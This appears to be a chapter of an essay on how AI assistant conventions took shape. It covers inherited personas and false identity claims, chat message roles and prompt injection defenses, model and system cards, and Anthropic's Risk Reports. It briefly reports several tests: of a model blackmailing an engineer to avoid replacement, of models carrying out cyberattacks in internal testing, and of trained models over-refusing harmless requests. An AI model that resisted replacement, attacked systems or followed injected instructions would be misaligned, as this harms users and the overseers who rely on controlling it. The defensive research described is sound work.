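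Marks and colleagues think this may gradually create a concept of the AI assistant that later models build on. They suggest, for example, that if developers didn't adjust emotional language in post-training, models would probably copy the emotional expressions of earlier assistants. A company that wanted something different would have to filter a vast amount of text or use part of its post-training to counteract it, because it couldn't remove the text that its competitors' products had already left on the web.

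A habit such as adding cautious disclaimers could outlast the training that produced it, because new models are trained on text containing millions of old disclaimers. Distillation could have the same effect. The habit would then look like a natural property of language models, even though it came partly from ChatGPT.

### Models that give the wrong name

A false identity is the easiest inherited trait to measure. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested 27 models with 77 questions on topics such as their names and makers, and found that 7 misrepresented themselves. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models claimed to come from the wrong developer. Five named OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic (some gave more than one answer). The two studies used different models and questions, so their similar rates, 26 and 27 percent, don't show that the problem held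 steady.

In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) gave 16 models harder tests. They hid questions about identity inside stories, puzzles and pictures, and followed up to three times if a model evaded them. The share of conversations in which a model directly claimed a false identity ranged from 0 to 82 percent and was highest for MiniMax-M2.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Nano and xAI's Grok-4.1-fast were close to zero. Most of the false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The prompts were designed to cause confusion, so ordinary users would see far fewer false claims.

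A model can give the wrong name for itself because of deliberate distillation or because of contamination, meaning chatbot text that its developer picked up by accident. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to acknowledge that OpenAI had developed it and sent a user to an OpenAI web page. iFlytek denied that Spark was a rebranded ChatGPT and blamed training data that many developers share.

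Li and colleagues tried to settle such cases by comparing how often models used different parts of speech. Versions of the same model had similar patterns, while the models that confused their identities differed from one another. They concluded that the false names were hallucinations, not signs of copying. Their test is reasonable evidence against a relabeled copy of ChatGPT but much weaker evidence against distillation, because a developer could mix a few thousand ChatGPT answers into a larger dataset and produce a model that has its own style but occasionally gives the wrong name.

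The name a model gives for itself sometimes helps identify where it learned that name. Google's Gemini-Pro identified itself as Baidu's Wenxin when users asked in Chinese. Google had little obvious reason to distill a Baidu model, so Chinese web text about chatbots seems a likelier source. Where a developer publishes its training data, as Ai2 does, outsiders can search the data for another model's answers. Otherwise, the best evidence comes from the company whose model may have been copied. Anthropic's accusations against DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot relied on records of accounts and exchanges, which are far more informative than the name a model gives.

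Developers can fairly quickly correct the name a model gives itself. By the time Li and colleagues tested Spark, it answered every identity question with a fixed sentence naming iFlytek. Krishna and Jain found that the rate of direct false claims fell from 61 to 11 percent between two versions of Moonshot's Kimi, and from 74 to 14 percent between two versions of Alibaba's Qwen. They suspect the companies strengthened their identity training. The newer models may still have inherited as much from other chatbots, because a developer can teach a model its proper name with a small set of examples and leave its tone and hedging habits as they were.

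### Richer characters

If the description is too thin, a developer can write a fuller one. Anthropic began doing this in 2024 with Claude 3, the first model to which it added what it calls character training. The model writes several replies to a message and ranks them by how well they fit a list of traits, and Anthropic trains on the rankings. Willison (2024) quotes the company's aim of producing traits like curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. Askell, first author on the 2021 paper, leads this work, according to Time.

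The description has since become much longer. In late 2025 Richard Weiss, a user, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a document about its core values. Willison reports that Askell confirmed Anthropic had used the document in training. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Marks and colleagues describe it as partly an attempt to create a new archetype for AI, with traits that fictional characters seldom have, such as comfort with being switched off or having no lasting memory.

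In replies to readers, nostalgebraist favored going further. Companies would stop pushing for helpfulness and harmlessness separately and instead write a good character who would be both as a result. Refusals would then be easier to predict, because people who knew the character would know what it would not do. One reader defended the thin description, arguing that the laboratories feel entitled to rule out obviously bad behavior but are less sure that they have the authority to decide everything else about a character that so many people will talk to. That is a serious objection, but any details the laboratories leave out will come from text on the web instead.

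Anthropic's experience suggests that the details of the assistant's character are not hard to change, since the company did not have to wait for its competitors and its customers did not have to learn anything new. But Claude is still a single, helpful assistant that talks like a person.

### Systems without a character

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to avoid building an agent. In 2025, he and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would have no goals of its own. One part would generate explanations of the available data and estimate how likely each is to be true, and the other would use those explanations to answer questions with probabilities. The system would treat a sentence as evidence that somebody wrote it and then estimate whether it is true, whereas a chat model learns to continue what people write. One proposed use is as a guardrail that would estimate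 the chance that another AI system's planned action would cause serious harm, and block the action if the chance was too high.

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea. The design was not a workable alternative when companies settled on the chat assistant, and commercial demand now favors agents that carry out tasks. A developer could also turn a good question-answering system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and then taking that action, so the design depends on developers choosing not to do this.

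Tools without a persona were available much earlier. GitHub Copilot began in 2021 as an autocomplete that continued a programmer's file, and added a chat assistant in 2023. Autocomplete works well when the user's document already shows what should come next, but it is less convenient for someone who wants to explain a problem and ask follow-up questions.

An assistant made to describe itself as a tool is still a character, and ChatGPT's reminders that it was only a text generator were part of that character's dialogue. Marks and colleagues suspect that training a model to deny having emotions may backfire. Because the model has learned mostly from human text, the training may teach it that the character has feelings and is hiding them.

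### Whether pretraining would have produced it anyway

Much of the evidence for the persona selection model also suggests that the industry converged on the assistant persona partly because it was easy to find. People wrote most of the training text, so a model that has to play one side of a conversation will draw on human speakers. Marks and colleagues argue that reusing this ability to imitate human speakers is the simplest way for post-training to succeed. The assistant axis exists before post-training begins. AI Dungeon's players and Anthropic's researchers also reached a similar character with little effort.

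This argument explains why a conversational assistant would seem human, but not why developers made conversation the main way to use language models, which can also continue code or a notebook file with no speaker in it. It also doesn't explain an assistant's particular personality, since Microsoft's Sydney and Claude 3 were both human-like but had little else in common. So the human manner probably comes from the training text, while the mild tone, the stock disclaimers and the habit of claiming to be ChatGPT look more like products of history.

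Readers of nostalgebraist's essay suggested pretraining models on text up to different years and turning each into an assistant, which could help separate the two. Askell's 14 conversations would make a suitable common prompt, since they predate ChatGPT. If a model pretrained only on text written before 2022 still produced the familiar disclaimers, the disclaimers could not have come from web text by or about ChatGPT. The main difficulty is that less text is available for earlier years, so the models would also differ in ability.

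## The system, user and assistant message format

A chat model acts as an assistant most reliably when its input follows a particular layout. Without that layout, a model may continue the text, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with the request for a cat poem. Most developers use the same basic layout, a series of messages each labeled with a role. The system message holds the product developer's standing instructions, the user message holds what a person typed, and the assistant message holds the model's reply.

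### One conversation in two forms

Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* gives an example in which a user says hello, the assistant offers to help, and the user asks for a new pair of shoes. The developer's code sends this conversation as a list of three messages, each with one field for the role (user or assistant) and one for the text.

A small program called a chat template joins the list of messages into one string before the model receives it. The string starts with a marker that opens a message, then the word "user", a line break, the person's greeting and a marker that closes the message. The other two messages follow in the same form. At the end, the template adds another opening marker and the word "assistant", and the model writes what comes next. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model continues a sequence of tokens, just as a purely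 pretrained model does.

### From transcripts to a shared interface

Anthropic's 14 invented conversations of 2021 labeled the speakers "Human" and "Assistant" in ordinary text, so a user could type a line that looked like the assistant's. OpenAI's Chat Markup Language (ChatML), introduced in March 2023, instead used special tokens, which are reserved entries in the model's vocabulary that well-built software does not produce from ordinary typing. According to Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)*, OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on tokens that separate the parts of a prompt. In the announcement, which Keshwani quotes, OpenAI told developers that the model still received the messages as one sequence of tokens.

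Most developers never had to write the markers, because they sent a list of messages to OpenAI's Chat Completions interface and OpenAI's servers converted it into marked text. The earlier Completions interface, from June 2020, had accepted a single block of text. By July 2023 the chat version accounted for 97 percent of OpenAI's GPT API usage, according to ITPro's *GPT-4 API is now generally available to paying customers* (2023). That figure is weak evidence of the format's merits, because developers who wanted GPT-4 had to use it. The same month, OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* announced plans to retire older Completions models and recommended that customers move to chat.

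Other companies then copied the interface. Willison describes it as an ad hoc standard that the industry has widely cloned, and asimovaddendum's *Chat Templates* finds that access to models has largely unified around OpenAI's version. These are informed descriptions rather than counts. In practice, a developer can often move an application from one company's model to another's by changing an address, a password and the model's name.

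The strings that models read did not become uniform. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (2023) warned that developers had trained their models on very different formats, and using the wrong one usually made a model much worse without producing an error message. Its solution was to store each model's template with the model so that software could apply the right one automatically. ChatML became a common choice, and PyTorch's *ChatMLTemplate* calls it the default for Hugging Face models. But templates still cause trouble. *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates*, a volunteer's repair of the official templates for several recent Qwen models, reached version 22.3.

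### Why this resembles a technical standard

A shared interface reduces the work of connecting applications to models. Suppose ten applications each need to work with six companies' models. If every company has its own interface, the applications' developers must write 60 connections. If all of them use one format, each application and each company has to support it once, for a total of 16 implementations. Adding an eleventh application then takes one more implementation instead of six. These are increasing returns of the kind Arthur modeled, and they don't depend on the format being especially good.

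The parts also depend on each other, as typists and keyboards did. A developer that changes its markers has to convert its training conversations, retrain the model on them and publish a new template. The people who test models must adapt too. Hugging Face introduced stored templates in October 2023 but didn't use them in its public ranking of open models until the following year (Hugging Face, *Evaluations with Chat Formats*, 2024). If the change affects the interface, thousands of outside programs may also need new code.

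OpenAI's conduct suggests that its Chat Completions interface has hardened into an industry default. In 2023, the company was willing to move customers off models that used its three-year-old Completions interface. But when it introduced a successor to Chat Completions in 2025, it called Chat Completions "an industry standard" and promised to support it indefinitely. It planned to shut down its Assistants interface, which also dated from 2023. One plausible reason for the different treatment is that other companies had copied Chat Completions, and dropping an interface that rivals still offer makes it easier for customers to leave. Another possible reason is that Assistants had never left beta.

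Software can translate between formats much more easily than a railway can convert its track. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations from many companies through one library, LiteLLM, that handles the differences. Translation weakens the lock-in, particularly for the hidden markers, which a developer can change without its customers noticing if it also updates the template.

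### Authority attached to a label

The system, user and assistant labels originally marked who was speaking. Developers now also rely on them to establish whom the model should obey. A system message might forbid an email assistant from forwarding private mail, and the model should follow that rule even if an email in the inbox contains an instruction to forward everything. But the model receives the rule, the user's request and the email in the same stream, so text in a document can act as an instruction, a problem known as prompt injection.

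The roles did not always separate people from documents, either. OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec, in a copy published as DaoCloud's *Large Language Model Spec*, uses the user role both for what people type and as a general container for any other material the model needs, so a pasted report could carry the same label as the request to summarize it.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined models' internal activity and found that they identify who is speaking more by the style of the text than by its role label.

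### Training models to respect the order

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed an explicit ranking, with system messages first, user messages second, the model's own outputs third and tool outputs, such as search results, last. Under this ranking, a model should follow a lower-ranking instruction if it fits with the higher ones, and otherwise ignore it or refuse.

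The researchers generated two kinds of training example. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into pieces, put the pieces in messages of different rank, and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared the result with a version that had similar training without the examples.

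The trained model was more robust on every main test, by up to 63 percent, and improved by up to 34 percent on kinds of attack that the researchers deliberately left out of training. Describing the ranking in a system message instead of training the model on it worked far less well. The main drawback was that the trained model more often refused harmless requests that resembled attacks. Wallace and colleagues also trained it to ignore every instruction it found on a web page or in a tool's output. That rule is too blunt for a user who wants an agent to follow the steps in a file. They expected powerful attacks to keep working.

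OpenAI has since added a developer role between system and user. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) defines the resulting rule as a filter on all possible replies. The filter goes through the roles in the order system, developer, user and tool, each time keeping only the replies that also satisfy that role's instructions. It skips any role whose instructions would leave no replies. Suppose the system message requires JSON (a structured data format), the developer requires the word "kiwi", and the user wants plain prose. The model replies in JSON that contains "kiwi" and ignores the user's instruction, because no reply can be both JSON and plain prose.

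Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts like this while a second model invented new attacks. GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent, and from 63.8 to 88.2 percent against people who adapted their attacks to it. Its reasoning and mathematics scores held steady. But its win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary chat questions fell from 71 to 66 percent, and a measure of how much users like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The researchers call these declines slight, but a company that sells a chatbot watches such numbers closely.

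Copying OpenAI's interface does not give a model this training. McCauley and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer found that models followed a system instruction over a conflicting user message 84.6 percent of the time on average, but followed the user's task over conflicting text from a tool only 69.6 percent of the time. On the tool test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100 percent, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 33.7 percent and one large Qwen 3 model scored 5.4 percent. A developer may be able to switch between these models without changing any code, but the "tool" label offers almost no protection with the Qwen model.

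A model that resists every attack in a fixed test set can still be vulnerable to other attacks. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B resisted every prewritten attack in one test set, but up to 97 percent of attacks succeeded when another model was trained to write them.

### Separating instructions from data inside the model

Some researchers think training alone cannot solve this. A model begins by converting each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a word normally has the same embedding in a trusted instruction as in a stranger's email. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no defense working only inside such a model can guarantee separation. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, even the best possible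 detector of where a piece of text came from has an error rate of

½ × (1 − *T*),

where *T* is 0 if the model represents the two kinds of text identically and 1 if the representations never overlap. At *T* = 0.98 the detector is wrong 1 percent of the time. The overlap is certain for single words. For the richer representations that a model builds from context, Pant and colleagues assume it. Their argument also allows errors to become very rare, so it rules out a guarantee but not a useful defense. It does not cover systems in which a separate program decides whether the model may act.

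*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives data different embeddings from instructions. It groups the numbers in each data token's embedding into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), while instructions keep their original numbers. The two are then distinguishable from the model's first layer, and a developer can add the rotation to an existing model without repeating pretraining. Scores for separating instructions from data were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than for ordinary models that used markers and a written explanation. On one set of injections, the average success rate fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent, though none of the training examples concerned attacks. On another set, it fell only from 45 to 36 percent.

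Shilov and colleagues instead changed attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. A large model has thousands of attention heads working in parallel. The new method gives each head adjustable gates that scale its attention to trusted and untrusted text. If a head divides its attention equally between a user's request and an injected command, and its gates multiply those shares by 1 and 0.1, the request gets about 91 percent of the attention. Other heads can still attend to the untrusted text, so the model can summarize it.

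They compared the gates with SecAlign, a defense that uses DPO to teach a model to prefer the user's instruction to an injected one. Both used the same training recipe, but SecAlign adjusts hundreds of millions of parameters in the larger model, while the gates adjust only 46,080. The last column shows scores on a test of academic knowledge with five worked examples in the prompt.

| Model and defense | Highest success rate of trained attackers | Knowledge test |
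|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, no added defense | 97% | 68.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, SecAlign | 85% | 59.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, gates | 10% | 67.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no added defense | 99% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, SecAlign | 82% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, gates | 1% | 54.8% |

ASIDE did badly in the same study, usually failing to produce usable tool calls. It completed only 10 percent of tasks on one agent test and almost none on three others. Three of the study's researchers had also worked on ASIDE, so rivalry is an unlikely explanation. Even with the gates, attackers with full access to the model succeeded half the time, though they needed about three times as much computing.

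These results do not show that the industry passed over a better design in 2023. Wallace and colleagues still listed special embeddings for each rank as future work in 2024, and the first method that combined strong separation with working tools appeared only in October 2026. If developers still ignore such methods in a few years, the case for lock-in will be much stronger.

### Replaced or extended

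So far developers have extended the format. XTuner's *Chat Template Description* explains that Harmony, the format for OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, reserves the system message for settings such as reasoning effort and puts the application's instructions in a developer message. Harmony also has separate channels for reasoning, tool use and the final answer. The model still reads a single stream with markers, and OpenAI warns that the model will not work correctly without the markers.

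Responses, the successor to Chat Completions, handles a list of items, which can be messages, tool calls or pieces of reasoning. OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* recommends it for all new projects, and VentureBeat quotes an OpenAI leader who said that models are not equally intelligent through the two interfaces. But one developer in the forum thread *Introducing the Responses API* was reluctant to switch unless Responses became an industry standard, because the older interface made it easier to move from GPT-4.1 to a Meta model. OpenAI has kept both interfaces available, and in September 2026 it listed a new model, GPT-6.1 Sol, for each (OpenAI, 2026).

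A shared specification based on Responses followed in January 2026. Open Responses' *Specification* defines common items for any company's models and lets companies add their own. Its messages keep their role labels. Early adopters include Hugging Face, Vercel and the makers of several programs for running models locally, according to InfoQ (2026), which quotes a commenter who found an open standard built on OpenAI's interface "slightly ironic, but practical". Willison (2026), in *Open Responses*, had hoped for a standard based on Chat Completions because so many products had copied it, but thought the newer design suited reasoning models better. In March, Chen, Jalil and Cocker (2026), in *Multi-Provider Extensions for Agentic AI Inference APIs*, used Responses as the reference for a proposed internet specification. Responses may therefore eventually replace Chat Completions, but it would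 keep the roles.

Some standards in this field started outside OpenAI. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives applications a common way to connect models to outside tools, and OpenAI added support for remote MCP servers to Responses in May 2025, according to OpenAI's *How can I use the Chat Completion API?*. MCP works alongside the message format but makes the format's weakness matter more, because each new connection can bring in text that nobody in the conversation wrote.

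An agent may read one sentence from its user and hundreds of pages from tools. The "tool" label covers both a company's own database and a stranger's web page, which deserve very different levels of trust. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) identifies the small set of roles fixed during training as a bottleneck for this reason. Adding a trust level to each item would be a modest change to the interface. Training models to follow those levels would be harder, because every developer would need new training examples and tests. Without that training, a model could receive the labels and behave as if they weren't there.

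## Model cards and system cards

Many developers publish model cards alongside their models. A developer can easily copy the format without doing the testing behind it, because writing the headings takes much less work than running the tests whose results belong under them.

### A short form for reporting errors by group

The idea came from nine researchers, eight of them at Google. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that every released model should come with a record one or two pages long, in nine sections:

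1. Model details, such as the developer, version and license
2. Intended use, including uses the developer advises against
3. Factors that may affect performance, such as people's age or the recording equipment
4. Metrics
5. Evaluation data
6. Training data
7. Quantitative analyses, with results for each factor alone and in combination
8. Ethical considerations
9. Caveats and recommendations

The main purpose of model cards was to show how well a model works for different groups of people. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she later documented much higher error rates for darker-skinned women. An overall score can hide such differences. Suppose a face detector fails on 2 percent of 900 photos of lighter-skinned people and on 30 percent of 100 photos of darker-skinned people. It makes 48 errors in 1,000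 photos, so its developer could truthfully advertise 95 percent accuracy.

Mitchell and colleagues also wanted model cards to report results for combinations of groups, and explained why with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges saw no discrimination against Black women because the company employed many women and many Black people. But the women it hired were white secretaries, and the Black people it hired were male factory workers.

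The model card proposal left companies much discretion over what to disclose. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that developers might be unable to describe their training data in practice, and said model cards should not force anyone to reveal proprietary methods. They also hoped developers would fill in the cards out of self-interest, because informed users could choose between models more easily.

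### From model card to system card

Hugging Face displays a model's README file on the model's page as its card, and supplies developers with a template. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual headings as training, evaluation, uses, limitations, environmental impact, citation and how to get started. Results by group no longer have their own section, though the template has a place for them under evaluation.

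IBM researchers had proposed a rival format, FactSheets, based on the declarations in which suppliers certify that a product meets a standard. No published test seems to have compared how well the two formats inform readers, so model cards probably spread more because of Hugging Face's website than because of any demonstrated advantage.

OpenAI changed what these cards covered in March 2023 with its system card for GPT-4, which ran to about 60 pages. A system card covers a model together with its safeguards. More than 50 outside experts had tried to get harmful behavior out of the model, and bias was one of about a dozen subjects the card reported on, along with weapons, cybersecurity, disinformation and invented facts. The Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, checked whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources without help, and found them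 ineffective at it. OpenAI's technical report gave no details of the model's size, training data or computing, citing competition and safety.

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 was more than 100 pages long and included an alignment assessment, with tests of whether the model would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced.

Some of this change is justified. A smile detector has one task and a measurable error rate for each group, whereas people use a chat model for thousands of tasks, few of which have a single right answer. Chat models also raise risks that a smile detector did not, such as helping someone design a biological weapon. But the original question still applies. Developers can test whether a chat model gives worse medical advice to some groups than to others, but the card format no longer puts much pressure on them to do so.

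### How much of the form developers fill in

Liang and colleagues examined every model on Hugging Face as of October 1, 2022. Only 32,111 of the 74,970 models (42.8 percent) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads. The figures below show how many cards had each section.

| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
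| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The researchers' program searched for keywords, so these rates measure whether a section exists, not its quality. Developers who reported test results tended to give one figure for the whole test set, which Mitchell and colleagues had wanted to prevent. Rates for most sections were also falling as the site grew. Training was an exception, and so was environmental impact, because model-building software had automatically written 542 of the 639 environmental sections. People may have written the other 97 themselves, or about one card in 330.

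Liang and colleagues also tested whether a good card attracts users. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, spent about 40 minutes per model writing detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The team compared these models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards with those of 92 similar models whose pages they left alone.

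For the 16 models in the second batch, downloads rose by 29 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 10.6 to 47.5 percent, while the comparison models showed no significant change. For the 26 in the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2 percent, compared with 2.4 percent for the comparison models, so the cards had no visible effect. The researchers' suggestion that Thanksgiving may have depressed the first batch's figures is hard to accept, because they uploaded the second batch only a week later and the holiday fell within three weeks of both. With so few models, a sudden rise in the popularity of one or two could have produced the second batch's increase. These results therefore give only weak support to Mitchell and colleagues' hope that cards would bring enough benefit to justify the effort of making them.

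### Scores on the Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities score the largest developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored in the middle.

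The drop overstates how much individual companies changed, because the 2024 edition covered only developers that had agreed to file their own reports, and the researchers later revised their criteria. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) graded 13 companies, seven of which filed reports. The researchers compiled the other six reports, including those for Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The scores are still informative. The companies with the longest system cards got middling scores because they publish much more about how their models behave in tests than about what went into them or what happens after release.

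In a summary published by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the researchers conclude that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to care about it, not on industry-wide incentives. But their own report, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, shows that on questions about how developers built their models, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points on average as the other nine. Business customers, unlike members of the public, can ask for documents before they sign a contract. With only four such companies, though, one or two unusually open ones could explain much of the gap.

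### What happens when a card is late

If publishing a card is a real norm, a developer that skips one should attract complaints and feel obliged to answer them. Google provided a good test on March 25, 2025, when it made Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental free to everyone without publishing anything about the model's safety testing. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini explained the missing card by calling the model an experimental release.

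Google published a six-page card in mid-April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" and found its lateness and lack of detail worrisome, according to Fortune. A longer report followed in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google in an open letter of failing to honor its international commitments. Google told TIME that it was honoring them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model. The institute received the model only after its public release.

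Critics had said much the same in April, when Fortune (2025) reported that the missing card appeared to break promises from a White House meeting in 2023 and a summit in 2024. Google had agreed to publish reports on significant new models, but not clearly on the day of release, so its denial is defensible. It is less convincing given what the reports are for, since one published three months late is of little use to someone deciding in March whether to rely on the model.

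Other lapses that year played out similarly. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", and safety researchers criticized Meta's Llama 4 card as too thin. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a card. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called this reckless and a break with industry practice, and xAI published a card the following month.

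Google and OpenAI each argued that a particular model was an exception, which only makes sense if there is a rule, and none of these companies claimed that it owed the public nothing. Google and Meta have also published cards for later models. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, which turns the documents into trading cards so that readers can compare safety evidence, includes Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. So by 2025 the leading American companies treated a card as expected, but they disagreed about when to publish it and how much it should contain.

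### Open-weight developers in 2026

Hugging Face provides a blank card for each model a developer uploads, and popular models nearly always have at least some of it filled in. *AI Transparency Atlas*, a December 2025 study, examined 100 cards and found that more than 90 percent covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 60 percent named uses the model was not meant for, and only about 20 percent discussed how to interpret its workings. These rates are much higher than those Liang and colleagues found, but the difference doesn't show a trend, because the 100 cards were hand-picked and the earlier study covered all of Hugging Face.

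Training data remains the largest omission. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The exemption that Mitchell and colleagues allowed in 2018 has become ordinary practice. Disclosure is technically possible, since Ai2 publishes its training data and, as Mozilla notes, a Swiss public consortium released its model's weights, data and training code together.

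A card written at release also can't describe what people later do with a model. A 2026 study by the nonprofit Partnership on AI looked at whether 13 developers share information on usage, report incidents and support research on social effects, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

### What California and the European Union require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned part of the norm into law. By the time developers release a new model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, they must publish its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and, for each such model, summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. The statute names system cards and model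 cards as acceptable places for the information about each model. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

The EU's Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It asks for two documents:

| Document | Main contents | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Model Documentation Form | Architecture, training data, computing, energy use | Companies building on the model, and regulators on request |
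| Model Report, for the most capable models only | Risk assessments, safeguards, and why the developer considers the risk acceptable | The EU's AI Office, before the model goes on the market |

Developers do not have to publish the form, and they must publish a summary of the Model Report only if doing so would help to assess or reduce the risks. Open-source models are exempt from the form unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

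California's law makes it harder to repeat what Google did in 2025. A company might still call a model experimental, because sharing a model primarily to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as a release under the law, but that would be hard to argue about a product anyone can use for free. The law does little to prevent cards that are short on detail. It sets no minimum number of tests and no standard for running them, so a large developer could comply with a few pages. The EU asks for much more detail, but less of it is public.

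Neither requires developers to report results by group, which was the card's original purpose. Lawmakers have written the 2023 version into law, with its emphasis on severe risks. The format remains easy to change, since California accepts the information as part of any larger document.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

A system card lists test results and largely leaves the reader to work out whether they show that the model is safe. It also appears when the model is released, by which time the company's own staff may have used it for months. Anthropic has tried to fix both problems. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting against human intentions in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. They published the report with an internal review and a review by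 METR.

Anthropic now issues a Risk Report every three to six months. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the August 2026 edition is 186 pages long and covers two unreleased models, one of which, Model 2, is used heavily by Anthropic's staff. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after several of its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

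Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument on misalignment into eight numbered claims. One is that the models probably have no strong abilities they are hiding. Another is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. Four narrower arguments support the claim about pervasive misalignment, based on earlier models, deliberate attempts to train misaligned models, the training of the current models, and tests of them. Anthropic judges that each argument alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

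Combining checks is reasonable if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose two checks would each miss a badly misaligned model 20 percent of the time. Both would miss it 4 percent of the time if their failures were unrelated, but 20 percent of the time if the same cause always made both fail. One such cause could be the model recognizing that it is being tested, and Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that this may be more common than it believes.

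Setting out the steps like this gives critics specific steps to criticize, and the report also contains admissions that no law required. Headings in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* refer to a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behavior and to unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

### METR's reviews

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 edition, had already concluded that Anthropic did not adequately support its claim that the risk from models automating research was very low.

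In October, METR reviewed the August edition's section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. Based on examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

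This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Veto power normally raises the suspicion of a friendly verdict, so the review's severe criticism is more credible than its agreement. The agreement also rests on the model's limited ability, an argument that gets weaker with each new model.

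METR had more access for its next review, which covered automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which Anthropic had said they had not. The threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress relative to the pace before AI sped it up, which is hard to measure from inside a company, let alone outside.

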